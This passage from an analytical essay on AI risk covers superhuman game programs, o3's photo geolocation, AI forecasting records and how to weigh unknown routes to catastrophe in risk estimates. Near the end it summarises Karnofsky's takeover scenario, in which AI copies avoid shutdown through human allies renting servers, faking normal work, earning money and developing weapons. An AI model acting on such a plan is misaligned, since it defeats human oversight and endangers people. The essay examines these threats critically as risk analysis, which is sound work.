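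Sanders is probably still right that a grandmaster would beat a queenless program in a long game, but his figure of 1,500 is far too low for blitz. Without a rook, the program performed like a player rated about 2,900 in blitz and 2,300 in long games. Without a queen, it is nearly level in blitz with an International Master, whose rating is typically about 2,400. If extra time helped people as much here as it did against the rookless version, the program would play at about 1,800 in long games, but nobody has published a test of that.

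The winners in Jerusalem had to play almost perfectly. Every winner scored at least 97% for accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, while some players lost despite scoring more than 90%. A handicap that guarantees a win for a perfect player may therefore not protect people who make occasional mistakes. It protects them even less when they have to hurry, as engineers responding to a fast cyberattack would.

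### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero's moves might look familiar only because people notice the parts they already understand. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) therefore looked inside the program for ideas that people didn't have, then tried to teach people those ideas.

AlphaZero turns each chess position into a long list of numbers and searches through possible continuations. The researchers took a continuation that it preferred and several that it considered worse. They then looked for a set of weights *v* that gave the preferred continuation at least as high a score at every step:

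*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻.

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the program's numbers for the better and worse continuations. The researchers chose the set of weights that met these conditions with the smallest total size, which leaves most of the weights at or near zero. They counted each resulting *v* as a concept, and reversed the inequality for concepts AlphaZero avoided.

Many of these concepts were already known to people or worked in only one position. To find useful ones, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and tested it on new examples. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They removed more than a quarter of the rest because AlphaZero's games didn't consistently represent them better than human games did.

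Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. Every player improved, one from 0 out of 12 to 5 and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

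In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The only difference was that Black's pawn had moved, which weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost. Chess players know about weak kings and sacrifices, but the grandmaster had not thought of combining them this way.

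The study was small and had no comparison group that practised on unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for strange moves, or that the later puzzles may have been easier. They also chose concepts that another program could learn, so the results don't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas people would be unable to learn. The 97.6% figure doesn't measure that either, because familiar ideas also failed the test. The experiment gives some evidence that experts can learn from a superhuman program what they had failed to find themselves, although the grandmasters still missed more than half of its moves after the lesson.

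### How people changed their play after AlphaGo

Go players had a bigger shock than chess players. AI systems showed that the best human play had been well below what was possible. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, helped by a move that it estimated a human would choose only once in 10,000 times (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*). A year later a stronger version beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, by three games to none. Ke said computers had shown that "humans are completely wrong" about Go (Gobet and Sala, 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*). Within months AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without human games, beat the version that had defeated Ke by 89 games to 11.

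Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, measured what professional players learned from such programs. They took 5.8 million moves from games between 1950 and 2021 and used KataGo, another superhuman program, to judge each one. If KataGo's best move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gave 52%, the player's move scored

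100 − (55 − 52) = 97.

The average quality of moves hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, and then rose sharply. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Before superhuman AI, the first new move in a game was about 0.61 points worse than other moves, adjusting for who played it and when. Afterwards, it was about 0.09 points worse.

Shin and colleagues found that Go players improved even among the moves that differed from KataGo's choice, which suggests that they did more than memorise what the programs did. Players also made better moves after their opponents had left the program's recommended path. Move quality rose between moves 21 and 50 too, although 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody had played before by move 21. *Computers and chess masters* reports that Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly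 while others did, so the programs themselves seem to have caused much of the change.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) suggests that Ke exaggerated. Beheim compared more than 118,000 human games from 1600 to 2024, looking mainly at the first two moves. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018 but soon settled, and no new family of openings appeared. Players had experimented far more radically in the 1930s. Professionals in the AI era therefore played better within openings they already knew. However, Beheim left out games played by the programs themselves, so his results cover only what people adopted and may miss whatever they could not understand.

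Superhuman programs can also have weaknesses that their usual opponents never find. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by slowly surrounding one of its groups of stones while drawing its moves to other parts of the board. Researchers had discovered this trick only by training a second program to look for flaws in the first, but people could then understand and use it.

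### Why a richer game may give a different answer

In a comment on Sanders's post, Yudkowsky objected that chess is too simple to tell us much about the world. A superintelligence couldn't beat a short computer program at tic-tac-toe, but modern Russia could easily use its tanks to defeat the whole eleventh-century world. Yudkowsky thinks a stronger mind has a greater advantage in settings that are more complicated and less well understood, and that chess is closer to tic-tac-toe than to war.

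Go is a partial test because it has far more possible positions than chess. According to Beheim, no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By Elo's formula, even the best human should win fewer than one game in a thousand against it. In chess, the gap between Magnus Carlsen's peak rating and Sanders's figure for AlphaZero is only about 620 points, which would give Carlsen nearly 3% of the points in a match. The larger gap in Go supports Yudkowsky, but draws help a weaker player keep the gap small, and they are common in chess and very rare in Go. Chess and Go are also too few games to establish a trend.

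Another commenter replied that intelligence might bring smaller and smaller gains in a more complicated world. The commenter argued that Russia's advantage would come largely from its factories and weapons, and that two hundred people with modern knowledge but no equipment might not conquer the eleventh century so easily. This is a fair point about the example. A superintelligence might also know how to build something but lack the tools, at least at first.

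A setting can offer many possible plans and still be hard to learn about. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of practice games because a computer can apply the rules of Go exactly. Nobody has a simulator that exact for a war or a new kind of nanomachine, so a superintelligence would have much less chance to practise.

### Guessing where a photograph was taken

Guessing where a photograph was taken is closer to ordinary life than playing a board game, because anything in the picture might be a clue. In May 2025, Alexander tested o3 on one Google Street View picture and several of his own unpublished photographs.

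| Photograph | o3's first guess | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flat plain near the Texas–New Mexico border | Llano Estacado | Right region, about 110 miles off |
| Rocks and an invented flag in Nepal | Near Gorak Shep | Right |
| Student's room in northern California | Ohio State University, as a typical example | Wrong place, right period |
| Close-up of a lawn in Michigan | Pacific Northwest | Wrong |
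| Close-up of the Mekong River in Thailand | River Ganges in India | Wrong |
| House in Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota | Wrong |

The photograph of the river was little more than a brown rectangle, and the Mekong was o3's fourth guess. When Alexander told it that the picture was from 2008, the Mekong became its first choice, but it picked a spot more than a thousand miles from the right one. The house should have been easier to place than the plain, but o3 guessed Richfield, which is in the wrong state, though it looks uncannily like Alexander's old neighbourhood.

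On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander concluded that o3 relied on clues people can understand. He based this partly on o3's own explanations, which may not describe how it reached its answers. Its failures are better evidence, because it did badly on the close-ups, which contained few such clues. His *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* reported tests by readers. In one reader's set of ten photographs, o3 came within about three kilometres in four cases and was off by thousands of kilometres in three. That reader noticed that o3 did best at places tourists often photograph. It did badly on another reader's photographs of streets in Siberia. We would expect this pattern if o3 had learned from a huge number of photographs and was comparing new ones with them.

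Willison reports in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that Sam Patterson, an expert GeoGuessr player, narrowly lost to o3. Patterson's guess was closer in three of their five rounds, and he lost only because o3 was much closer in the other two. When he added false location data to the pictures, o3 detected that one tagged as a suburb of Bangkok looked like coffee-growing country in the Andes.

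All of these were informal tests of a model that newer ones have since surpassed.

### Two limits that people predicted in advance

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made two predictions about AI's limits that, unlike most such claims, are specific enough to test. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

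They argued that some errors in these tasks are unavoidable because the world is partly random, and that skilled people already come close to the limit. They think machines win at chess mainly because people calculate slowly, a weakness that matters little in most other work. Speed is certainly part of the explanation, but AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining only about a thousandth as many positions per second, so its evaluation of each position must have been better.

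A tie between AI systems and a team of professional forecasters would fit the first prediction, but it would not show that unavoidable error caused the tie, since two equally good forecasters may both be far from the best possible forecast. Results over several years would be better evidence. If people are already near the limit, AI systems should level off at about the professionals' standard. If they keep improving beyond that, people were further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. Heninger's pinball calculation shows that a limit of this kind can exist, but nobody has worked out where it lies for elections.

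Narayanan and Kapoor also leave open how much to allow for minor human weaknesses. Forecasters are often badly calibrated, meaning that events they call 80% likely don't happen 80% of the time, and people trying to persuade others run out of patience. If an AI beat trained people only because it was better calibrated or more patient, it would be unclear whether Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions had failed.

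A fair test of the second prediction has to involve asking people to do something that is really against their interests. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* tested whether language models could persuade people. In some tests, participants only had to say at the end whether they believed a claim, and in others they could give up a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often donate voluntarily, so such tests may reveal little about whether AI could get someone to do something dangerous.

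The same objection limits what an AI's success in such a test could show. If an AI raised more money than skilled fundraisers, that would be a reason to doubt that human persuaders are close to the limit, but it wouldn't settle the prediction about self-interest.

### How well people have forecast AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and superforecasters (people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests) for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's 2025 review compared their short-term forecasts, including some about how fast AI would improve, with what had happened since.

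The superforecasters and the specialists had both underestimated AI. They had forecast how well AI systems would do by 2025 on three standard tests, two of general knowledge and reading and one of mathematics, and whether one would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. On average across the four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. The biggest surprise was the gold-medal performance in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. By October 2026, AI systems had refuted conjectures that leading researchers believed.

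Faster progress in language models would raise the scores on all four questions, so the forecasters' errors on them are closer to one large error than to four independent ones. The same forecasters overestimated progress in some climate technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

People have also expected too much of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth College conference that launched the field hoped ten people could make significant progress towards human-like machines in two months. In 1993 Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and it did not arrive in that time. Since predictions have been badly wrong in both directions, it makes sense to allow for a wide range of dates. The recent mistakes by careful forecasters give particular reason to distrust anyone who says that AI can't do something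 within a few years. They give much less reason to doubt a limit from tested physics, because the forecasters were wrong about the speed of engineering.

### What narrow systems leave out

A chess program can make only legal moves, so its games can't show whether a more general system would find a way to win by means outside the game. Sanders doesn't expect a superintelligence to do much of this. If people asked one to make more paperclips, he thinks it would recommend better equipment, cheaper metal and well-placed factories. If they asked for a fusion power plant, he thinks it would start from known ways of confining hot gas, run simulations and choose experiments to improve the design.

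One commenter answered that the shortcuts missing from chess may exist in the physical world. Living cells already contain molecular machines that copy themselves, so a superintelligence might build similar machines instead of ordinary factories. Cells show that such machines are possible, but neither cells nor AlphaZero's games show how long it would take to design new ones or whether they would be useful for making paperclips.

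Game programs also have a clear goal, exact rules and nearly unlimited practice. A general system would often have to work without these, which could make it less capable than results in games suggest. But it could also combine skills that a game program lacks, such as persuading an engineer to run an experiment whose results it needs. Testing each skill separately would not show what it could do with all of them together.

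## How unknown possibilities should enter a risk estimate

Tests of today's AI systems can't rule out methods that nobody has thought of, so anyone estimating the risk from a superintelligence has to decide how much to allow for them. Making no allowance assumes that the list of known dangers is complete, but an allowance based only on what feels right could produce any estimate. Probability theory settles part of the question by showing how doubt about an argument should affect our confidence in its conclusion.

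### The chance that the argument is wrong

Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared it would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had analysed the danger, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A number that small can be right only if the physicists' reasoning contains no mistake, and the chance of a mistake is far greater than 10^−40.

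Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include that chance. Let X be the event we care about, and let A mean that the argument about it is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Therefore

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

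where the upright bar means "given".

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, then the overall chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

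A person who calls something impossible is claiming that P(X | A) is zero, which leaves only the second half of the formula. Let X now mean that some route to a catastrophe exists, in the sense of a method that would work if a superintelligence tried it. Suppose tested physics excludes the route, perhaps because it needs faster-than-light signals. If the argument has a 0.001 chance of being flawed, and the route would then have a 0.01 chance of existing, the result is

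0 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. Now suppose that only an engineering judgement excludes the route, as when someone says that nobody could get from a design to a working pathogen within a month. If the judgement has a 0.3 chance of being flawed, and the route would then have a 0.2 chance of existing, the result is

0 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

These inputs are illustrations, and nobody has measured them. But the results differ so much that a large gap would remain even if the inputs changed a lot. If the physics argument were ten times as likely to fail, and the engineering judgement a tenth as likely, the route that only engineering excludes would still be 60 times as likely to exist.

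To get from either result to the probability of a catastrophe, a forecaster would also have to consider whether anyone builds a superintelligence, whether it would try to use the route, and whether it would find the route before somebody stopped it.

The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not A), the probability of X if the argument against it is flawed. Finding a flaw in the argument against a route doesn't show that the route exists, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The case against squaring the circle in 1775, for example, was flawed but reached the right conclusion.

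Doubt about an argument doesn't always raise the estimate. Rearranging the formula gives

P(X) − P(X | A) = P(not A) × [P(X | not A) − P(X | A)].

Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed raises a risk estimate only if the event is more likely when the argument fails than when it is sound. This is nearly always true when the argument puts the probability close to zero, but very high estimates usually fall. Suppose an argument concludes that a superintelligence would destroy humanity with 95% probability. If there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and the probability would then be 30%, the overall figure is 82%.

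Ord and colleagues also apply this reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and we should take the report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, the 10% chance that they were right would still raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

### Where arguments fail

An argument about risk can fail in its theory, its model of the particular case, or its calculations. Ord and colleagues write the chance that all three are good enough as

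P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

For a limit on superintelligence, the theory might be a physical law, and the model might be a description of what the machine would have to do. Suppose the law has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the model one in 100 and the calculation one in 1,000. The argument then has about a 1.1% chance of failing, mostly because the model could be wrong. The 0.001 used above for tested physics is therefore reasonable only when the law applies very directly.

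The American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 produced a blast of 15 megatons, though its designers expected 6 (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*). They understood nuclear physics well, but their model left out a reaction in lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the bomb. Fallout spread over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

Calculation errors are common too. Hospital studies suggest that staff get about 1 or 2% of drug doses wrong, although patients' lives depend on the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues think risk assessors are probably more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude.

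Long arguments have more chances to go wrong. A safety analysis for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York, took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of one kind of disaster was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The analysis had used the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been around to notice if the Earth had not survived. Their corrected argument still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

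Independent arguments for the same conclusion greatly reduce the chance that it is wrong. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three reasons not to fear black holes from the Large Hadron Collider. Such black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they should stay electrically charged, and the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays. If they were both stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The arguments share some physics, so the real chance would be higher.

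### Adding up many routes

As with stories of exotic powers, many unlikely routes can add up to a large chance that at least one exists, but less so if they share an assumption. For ten routes, each with a separate 6% chance, the total is

1 − 0.94^10 ≈ 0.46.

Now suppose that a single engineering judgement excludes all ten. If that judgement is sound, none of the routes exists. If it is flawed, which has a 0.3 chance, each route has a separate 0.2 chance of existing. Each still has a 6% chance overall, but the chance that at least one exists is now

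0.3 × (1 − 0.8^10) ≈ 0.27.

Adding a thousand more routes of this kind could not raise the total above 0.3. If the ten routes were so alike that either all or none existed, the total would be only 6%.

By the same reasoning, a tested law is more useful than the figure for a single route suggests, because it limits the chance that any of the routes it rules out will work, which a long list of separate engineering judgements doesn't do. People can invent endless designs for perpetual motion machines, but the chance that any of them works can't exceed the chance that the argument from the conservation of energy fails.

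We don't know how many unlisted routes there are or what they have in common. A forecaster therefore can't simply put a large number into the formula, and has to judge the unlisted routes as a group.

### Which way humility points

Unlisted possibilities include dangers, but also obstacles that would stop a superintelligence, defences against it and benefits from building it. Castle Bravo's designers overlooked a reaction that made their weapon stronger. Ten years earlier, engineers at Hanford in Washington State met an unforeseen obstacle when their first large reactor shut down within about a day of starting. It was producing xenon-135, which absorbed enough neutrons to stop the chain reaction. The engineers solved the problem by loading fuel into spare channels that the designers had included as a safety margin.

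A precaution can also make an unknown danger worse. French doctors working on the Panama Canal put the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They didn't know that mosquitoes carry yellow fever, and the bowls gave the mosquitoes a place to breed (Karni and Vierø, 2010, *Reverse Bayesianism*).

The best reason to think that unknown possibilities raise the risk is that an agent needs only one plan that works and can keep searching when others fail. Unknown weaknesses also exist already, whereas an unknown defence protects no one until defenders discover it and put it in place.

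This reasoning depends on the agent being able to try or check its plans with little effort or risk. Suppose it has 100 plans, each with a 1% chance of working. If it can't check them in advance, and people would stop it after one failed attempt, its chance of success is only 1%. A plan to take control of a country would also need many steps, and an unforeseen obstacle at any step might make it fail.

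Defenders can search too, perhaps with AI systems of their own, and some defences work against attacks that nobody has foreseen. A good air filter removes viruses from a room whether or not anyone has studied them. The asymmetry is therefore strongest when searching takes few resources, can be done privately, and needs to succeed only once, as when a program looks for flaws in software it can copy and examine. It is much weaker when each attempt takes months and others can see it.

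Unknown benefits should count in the decision whether to build a superintelligence, but they lower the probability of a catastrophe only if they help to prevent one. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes deeper understanding as a source of power both to improve the world and to damage it. Steele and Stefansson similarly discuss a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Something nobody has thought of might make the results much better or much worse than expected.

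### A hypothesis for everything else

Probabilities for a complete set of alternatives have to add up to one. The statistician George Barnard objected that scientists can't meet this requirement, because they would have to list every hypothesis that might explain their data (discussion reprinted in *G.A. Barnard*, 2017). One solution is to add a catch-all hypothesis that all the listed ones are false.

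The catch-all matters most when people reason by elimination. Suppose a scientist gives four theories a probability of 0.2 each and leaves 0.2 for the catch-all. An experiment then rules out three of the theories. If the result was equally likely under the fourth theory and the catch-all, each now has a probability of 0.5. A scientist who had left out the catch-all would be certain of the fourth theory. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* uses a model of this kind to analyse the problem Stanford raised.

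We can't say what evidence the catch-all hypothesis predicts. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who tests five dishes at a restaurant for salmonella. The inspector expects 1% of dishes to be infected if the kitchen takes precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. Even if the kitchen takes no precautions, the chance of five positives is 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000.

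The inspector now wonders whether the test strips were contaminated, which would make every test positive. Suppose this explanation gets an initial probability of only 1%, and the two kinds of kitchen share the rest equally. After the five results, its probability is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.495 × 0.2^5 + 0.495 × 0.01^5) ≈ 0.98.

Before thinking of the strips, the inspector could have suspected that something was missing from the list, but could not have done this calculation.

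In 1970, the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony suggested giving the catch-all no numerical probability. A forecaster who follows his advice avoids false precision but still doesn't know how large a risk to report. John Earman described the catch-all as a well from which new theories could draw their probability, but worried that later theories would get less and less. If the catch-all starts with a probability of 0.2 and each new theory takes half of what remains, the fifth gets less than 0.01, however good it is.

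### What to do when the list grows

The economists Karni and Vierø propose a rule for revising probabilities when someone discovers a new possibility. Some probability moves from the old possibilities to the new one, and the ratios between the old ones stay the same. They call this reverse Bayesianism because ordinary Bayesian updating removes possibilities and redistributes their probability among the rest.

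Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that the first AI catastrophe will involve a virus, 2% that it will involve a cyberattack, and 94% that there will be no catastrophe. The forecaster then learns of a third kind of attack and gives it 10%. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the other figures shrink in proportion, to 3.6%, 1.8% and 84.6%, so a virus is still twice as likely as a cyberattack. The rule doesn't determine the 10% itself. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this, and compare it with the way ordinary Bayesian theory leaves people to choose their starting probabilities.

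Steele and Stefansson argue that the old ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, your partner claims to be working late, but you see her going into your best friend's house and conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, even though you had already considered both. A newly discovered attack could likewise change the relative probabilities of known ones, for instance by showing that some laboratory step is much easier than people thought.

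Both approaches so far concern what to do after a discovery. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet describe. Steele and Stefansson suggest that if you expect only to become aware of more possibilities, and not to become less rational, your present probability should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have later. Suppose you give the weather a 0.4 chance of being sunny, 0.4 of being cloudy and 0.2 of being something you haven't thought of. If you expect to raise the last of these to 0.3 once you know what it is, you should do so now. Otherwise somebody who knew your plans could offer you a series of bets that each looked fair but together guaranteed a loss.

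Forecasters can check their estimate of a danger against how it has changed over time. If it has risen every time they learned of a new route to the danger, and they expect that pattern to continue, their present estimate is too low by their own standards. But the check doesn't determine how much probability to reserve for unknown routes, since a forecaster who always reserves 1% and one who always reserves 50% could both pass it.

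### Using a range

Another approach, usually called imprecise probability, replaces a single probability with a set of them. Wenmackers and Romeijn use such sets to represent the catch-all. A forecaster might say that the probability of a successful unlisted route is between 1% and 30%, without treating any figure in that range as the best one.

A range can still be enough for a decision. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 2%. If every figure in the range is above 2%, the engineers should buy it. If the range runs from 1% to 30%, the safeguard is worth buying at some figures but not at others, so the engineers need a further rule, such as guarding against the worst figure they consider reasonable. They also have to choose the ends of the range themselves, because imprecise probability doesn't determine them.

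DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, draws the much more radical conclusion that impartial altruists can't say that one strategy is better than another, even when one of them is meant to reduce the risk of human extinction. Impartial altruists want to do the most good overall, counting every consequence, however distant. They can't conceive of many of these consequences, so he represents the value of each strategy by a range that allows for them. He argues that these ranges are too wide for impartial altruists to rank the strategies.

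DiGiovanni may be right that we can't rank strategies by all their effects. This is most plausible for the very long run, where an unforeseen effect could turn a benefit into a harm. The conclusion has less force for narrower aims, such as estimating the probability of one defined event. An engineer who has to stop a program from leaving a computer this year can learn from similar cases and doesn't need to know how the decision will affect people a million years from now. Critics also doubt that there is a clear point at which someone's understanding becomes too poor to support a best guess.

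### Pascal's mugging

If tiny probabilities count, a large enough threat seems to justify anything. In a story by Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a huge reward the next day. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, so the mugger raises the reward until it outweighs the low probability. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

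*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the comparison doesn't fit AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. This is a good answer to someone who dismisses a 6% risk, but it works less well for routes that tested physics excludes. If such a route had a one in 100,000 chance of existing, and would certainly kill all eight billion people if it did, expected deaths would be 80,000. A critic could demand a large budget to guard against it, and then do the same for a hundred other routes.

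Ord and colleagues face a similar objection, that by their reasoning nobody could safely drop a pencil, because the argument that pencils are harmless might be flawed. They answer that when there is no plausible way for an action to destroy the world, not doing it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two dangers cancel out. The same reply applies to a vague fear that some impossible-sounding technology might exist. A safeguard against the technology might just as easily help bring it about, as the bowls of water helped the mosquitoes. The reply doesn't apply when someone can describe how the harm would happen and how a precaution would reduce it.

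Pascal could also lower his probability as the promised reward grows, since anyone can name a bigger number. A forecaster should be similarly suspicious if a risk estimate is high mainly because of the claimed size of the catastrophe.

### Whether a reserve can justify any figure

A reserve is the probability that a forecaster sets aside for routes not on the list. In the discussion with Barnard, the statistician Dennis Lindley said he could give the unlisted hypotheses a probability of ε, a letter mathematicians normally use for a very small number. Barnard answered that ε "may be anything up to 1" and that the choice of letter had "an emotional significance" (*G.A. Barnard* (2015)). A forecaster who wants a frightening or reassuring total can get it by adjusting the size of the reserve. Since nobody can inspect the unlisted routes, the claim that some exist is also hard to prove wrong,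 as Barnett and colleagues complained.

Past surprises can partly constrain an estimate of how likely new ones are. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method for making such estimates, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If investigators sorted 200 computer break-ins by method and found 12 methods that had appeared only once, they should expect about 6% of future break-ins to use a method not yet in their records.

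The method works only if future cases come from the same source as past ones. A superintelligence would be a new kind of attacker, so 6% would probably be too low. Even so, a forecaster who proposes 60% would have to explain why the risk is ten times as high.

Forecasters can also check their past estimates against what happened. If they set aside a 10% probability for "something not on the list" on each of 100 questions, something unlisted should happen on about ten of them. If it happens on 30, they are setting aside too little. These tests can show that a forecaster habitually misjudges unlisted possibilities, but they can't confirm the right probability for an event that has never happened.

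### Danger without unknown powers

One can argue for taking the risk seriously without setting aside any probability for unknown possibilities. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together.

He starts with the cost of computing. He supposes that training the first human-level system takes about 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training could then run the system for

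10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years. It could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could do paid work and rent more computers, so their numbers might grow quickly.

The result depends heavily on how much more computation it takes to train the system than to run a copy. If training took only 10^26 operations and running a copy still took 10^14 a second, the same calculation would give about 30,000 copies. That is about as many workers as a large company has, and the number would have to grow a great deal to rival humanity. But a developer might have far more computing power than one training run used, and could then start with more copies.

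Karnofsky says AI systems might avoid being switched off by persuading or paying human allies to rent servers for them, or by making it look as though they were doing their normal work. They could then earn money, recruit more people and develop weapons from a place that nobody could easily shut down. He also thinks a balance of power among different companies' systems would fail if the systems cooperated against people.

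None of these methods requires new physics or would be unrecognisable to people, since criminals and rebel armies already use most of them. This partly provides the explanation Thorstad asked for. But Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the systems want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate, so he is describing what they could do, not how likely they are to try. His argument could also fail, for example if the systems turn out to be bad at keeping a secret among millions of copies.

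A person who accepts Karnofsky's argument can reject every story about exotic powers and still think the danger is serious. Someone who finds the argument unconvincing might put more weight on unlisted routes, but would then need to justify how much probability they set aside for them.

### Stating the list and the reserve separately

A forecaster can avoid much of the confusion by publishing the two parts of the estimate separately. The event needs a precise definition, such as a superintelligence seizing control of a major country before 2040. The forecaster then lists the known routes to that event and what each depends on, so that routes that share an assumption aren't counted as independent.

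Let *L* be the chance that at least one listed route succeeds if the superintelligence tries. Let *r* be the chance that an unlisted route succeeds if none of the listed ones does. The chance of success by any route is

*L* + (1 − *L*) × *r*.

Both *L* and *r* should account for unknown obstacles. If the listed routes seem to have a 25% chance of success, but there is a one in five chance that something unforeseen would stop them, then *L* is 20%. If the forecaster puts *r* between 5% and 30%, the total is between 24% and 44%.

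Those figures apply only if a superintelligence exists and makes the attempt. If the chance of that is 10%, the forecaster should report a risk of 2% from listed routes and a reserve of between 0.4% and 2.4%, for a total of between 2.4% and 4.4%. A reader who thinks the reserve is too large can replace it without redoing the rest. If a safeguard is worth buying at a risk of 2%, an engineer can choose it without settling the argument about unlisted routes.

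When somebody discovers a new route, the forecaster should move its probability from the reserve to the list, to avoid counting it twice. The reserve may then need to change again. If the new route was easy to find, for example, there may be many more like it.

Ord and colleagues recommend having one team estimate a risk while another tries to show that the danger is real. The second team could also look for routes to harm that are missing from the list. If it finds ten plausible ones in a week, the probability reserved for unknown routes should probably go up. If it finds none in a year of serious work, that probability can come down, but not to zero, because the team can find only routes that people are able to think of.
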